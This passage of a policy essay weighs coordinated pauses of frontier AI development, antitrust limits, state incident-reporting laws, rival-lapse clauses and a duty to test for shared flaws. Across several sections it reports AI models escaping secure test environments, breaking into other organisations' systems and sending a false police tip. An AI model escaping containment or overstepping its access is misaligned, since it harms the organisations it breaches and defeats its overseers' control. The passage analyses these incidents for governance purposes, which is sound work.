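Alaga and Schuett acknowledge having no empirical evidence for the benefits, because nobody has tried the scheme. They expect it to reward safety research and the sharing of results, since each developer would want the others' models to pass. But frequent shared halts would give each developer less reason to avoid its own failures, which is a strong argument for setting the danger threshold high.

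### Why competitors may not be allowed to agree

American antitrust law may forbid the second version outright. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as *illegal per se*, which means the companies cannot defend them by showing benefits. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop and sell products.

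Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

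A developer that pauses alone faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A contract between developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's products. Felstead notes that firm commitments, notices, checks and penalties would make developers keep to a pause, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

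Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could each promise to pause without discussing it with each other, or pass notices through a third party. They suggest the same precautions in Europe, where Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements that restrict competition. These precautions might reduce the legal risk, but uncoordinated promises are close to the voluntary version and have its weaknesses.

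A legal mandate would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. In the meantime, he wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because a few large firms already dominate the industry and could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

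### The offers of 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how AI already writes most of the company's code and considers what would happen if AI could design its own successors. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too "in a verifiable manner". It thinks one company could pause immediately, but that this would do little because it would mostly change who was in the lead.

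A credible pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to check the others. Anthropic compares this with arms control and considers AI the harder case, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. A pause would also need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but Anthropic did not propose any. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* likewise describes the plan as an extremely complex form of arms control.

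Some critics doubted that Anthropic's offer to pause was sincere. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thought the company was promoting itself before selling shares to the public and had no intention of pausing. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, mocked it for warning of disaster while racing ahead. The political economist Andrew Hall thought the proposal was less far-fetched than it would have seemed shortly before. Nobody can test Marcus's suspicion yet, because Anthropic doesn't have to act on its offer until someone builds a way to verify a pause.

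A call for a coordinated slowdown soon led to an antitrust lawsuit. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public that day. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies six days after the essay, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. The subscribers argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

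The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. This is close to Felstead's distinction between the versions of the scheme. The complaint is only an allegation, and public statements of agreement may fall well short of a contract. But a class action within a week of the essay is the sort of consequence he expected to discourage cooperation.

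Legal options looked limited. Huamani reports that Trump rejected the calls for regulation and that Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies.

In September, OpenAI stopped training for the second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). The security improvements it had made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. This was the individual pause in Alaga and Schuett's second step, but there was no mechanism to trigger the third.

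On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on a series of ceilings on how far AI may exceed human ability. No developer could pass a ceiling without showing adequate safeguards. The ceilings would apply to every developer even if none had failed. They would also avoid the problem of defining "similar" if everyone accepted one measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text.

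Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a ceiling based on perplexity to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can improve it without improving its predictions of text. If he is right, two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do, and the ceiling would restrict the wrong models. An agreement on ceilings would also raise the same questions under American law as an agreement to pause.

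### What the laws in force allow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek fines from a company that breaks these rules. The law does not let officials halt work at that company or its rivals.

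*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law. AI changes too quickly for legislators to be confident about detailed rules, so the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives government the means to check their claims. The resulting evidence should then help legislators write better laws. The quality of incident reports is therefore especially important, and the law had an early failure in this area.

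*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet its reporting threshold. Most of the incidents that the law, SB 53, covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The category closest to the hack covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody can therefore fall outside every category. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

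New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and follow the same pattern of published frameworks and incident reports. New York requires reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois adds annual audits by independent third parties from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and groups them around transparency, frameworks and reporting. A company breaches these duties only through its own conduct, so one developer's incident gives the states no new ground for penalising the others.

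Of these laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to allowing a sector-wide inspection. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission may evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, and an incident at one company could be a good reason to examine another's model. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that refuse. But it must deal with each developer separately, so a sector-wide halt would take a series of decisions, each with its own evidence.

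Rivals learn little from any of this. California keeps incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous summaries, beginning in 2027. A developer could read that another company's model had escaped a test environment but not learn how. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but it has no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

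OpenAI wants California's law to cover models that are still in training or testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI's amendment would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face hack. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed later, in which one of its models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The amendment might not cover that case, because the model only filled in a public form. Neither the amendment nor the present law would require anyone else to look for the same behaviour.

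A wider definition could trigger restrictions on the whole sector too often. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. A regulator could use reports on all of them to find patterns, but it could not sensibly halt the industry, or order new tests from every company, after each report. The law therefore needs a low threshold for reporting and a much higher one for triggering sector-wide measures.

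### Clauses that let one company's lapse loosen another's rules

Companies' own safety policies can instead let them loosen their requirements when a rival lacks safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger in the world had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Constantin reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because of the breakouts.

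Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. Anthropic wrote that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that it would add little to the risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so its decisions now depend more on what its rivals do.

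The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some dangers, because one developer's lapse can make another's safeguards less valuable. Suppose a would-be attacker can try two models. A careless developer's model helps him 90% of the time, while a careful developer's model helps him 5% of the time with safeguards and 90% without them. If his chances with each model are independent, the careful developer's safeguards lower his overall chance of getting help only from 99% to 90.5%. If the other developer had been equally careful, the same safeguards would have lowered it from 90.5% to under 10%.

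The reasoning fails for models that cause harm by themselves. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% yearly chance of a serious escape with strong safeguards and a 10% chance with weak ones. If one developer has weak safeguards, the chance of at least one escape is 17%. If the other four weaken theirs in response, it rises to 41%. One company's weak safeguards don't make the others' models less likely to escape, so the clause would add to the risk by spreading those weak safeguards to the other companies.

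OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows this process but does not stop it. A third developer could compare itself with OpenAI's new level, or with the original careless company, and reduce its own safeguards, and each step might look small. Companies could limit the damage by applying such clauses only to misuse, where attackers can switch models, and by restoring the old safeguards once the rival improves. Quick action by a regulator against the careless developer would help more, because no one would then have a reason to invoke the clause.

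### Making every developer test for the same flaw

A middle option between halting every developer and restricting only the one that failed is to require testing. When one developer has a serious failure, every comparable developer would have to test its own systems for the same problem and report the result, and officials would restrict only those whose systems failed the test. This duty would resemble an airworthiness directive that orders inspections, except that nobody would first have to prove that the systems share a design.

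Events in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence that one developer's failure can indicate similar problems at others. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar incidents, according to Torres (2026), in *Anthropic AI Models Broke Containment, Hit 3 Companies*. Its models had left security test environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. Mousicos (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, also reports the three breaches, and Constantin adds that Meta disclosed a similar breakout. But Anthropic's search was voluntary, so another developer's silence could mean either that it had searched and found nothing or that it had never searched.

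Such a duty could require the developer that had the failure to report it to a regulator within 72 hours, New York's limit, and to include the conditions in which it happened. The regulator would send the other developers a description with trade secrets removed. They would have perhaps 30 days to search their records and run the same test, with variations, on released models and those still in training. An outside examiner would repeat a sample of the tests, since the chemical industry's early reports to its association show that self-assessment can prove little.

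The description must be detailed enough to be useful, but instructions for reproducing a break-in can also be used to commit one. In such cases, the regulator could give an independent tester access to each developer's models and send each developer only its own results. Government testers already handle material of this kind.

As with the blackmail tests, a pass would not fully clear a company. Repairs can also fail, as OpenAI's second escape showed. The duty should therefore cover the surrounding security as well as the model's behaviour. ABC News reports that industry critics blame many of the incidents on the companies' own security lapses. If they are right, testing only the model would miss the cause of those incidents.

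The duty discourages reporting less than a coordinated pause does, because when a developer discloses a failure, its rivals have to do some testing but don't lose months of work. It also carries less antitrust risk. Exchanging facts about a flaw is much less like limiting output than a joint halt is, and if the law required the exchange, the companies would not need to make any agreement. Developers would still have some reason to wait for others to pay to discover problems, though each would at least have to test its own systems afterwards.

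If a serious flaw might do harm before the results arrived, officials could restrict only the activity that went wrong. After the Hugging Face hack, for instance, they could have told every developer to disconnect its test environments from the internet until an examiner confirmed that they were secure. Training and sales could have continued, so the order would have burdened developers little, and nobody would have had to define which models were similar to OpenAI's.

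This approach works less well if the danger is the capability itself. A model that can design a new pathogen has no faulty part to replace, and telling every developer to test for the same ability could encourage some to develop it. A regulator might then have to stop further training at every developer near that level of capability until each shows that its safeguards and security are strong enough. The regulator would need the legal power to do this and would have to define in advance which developers count as near.
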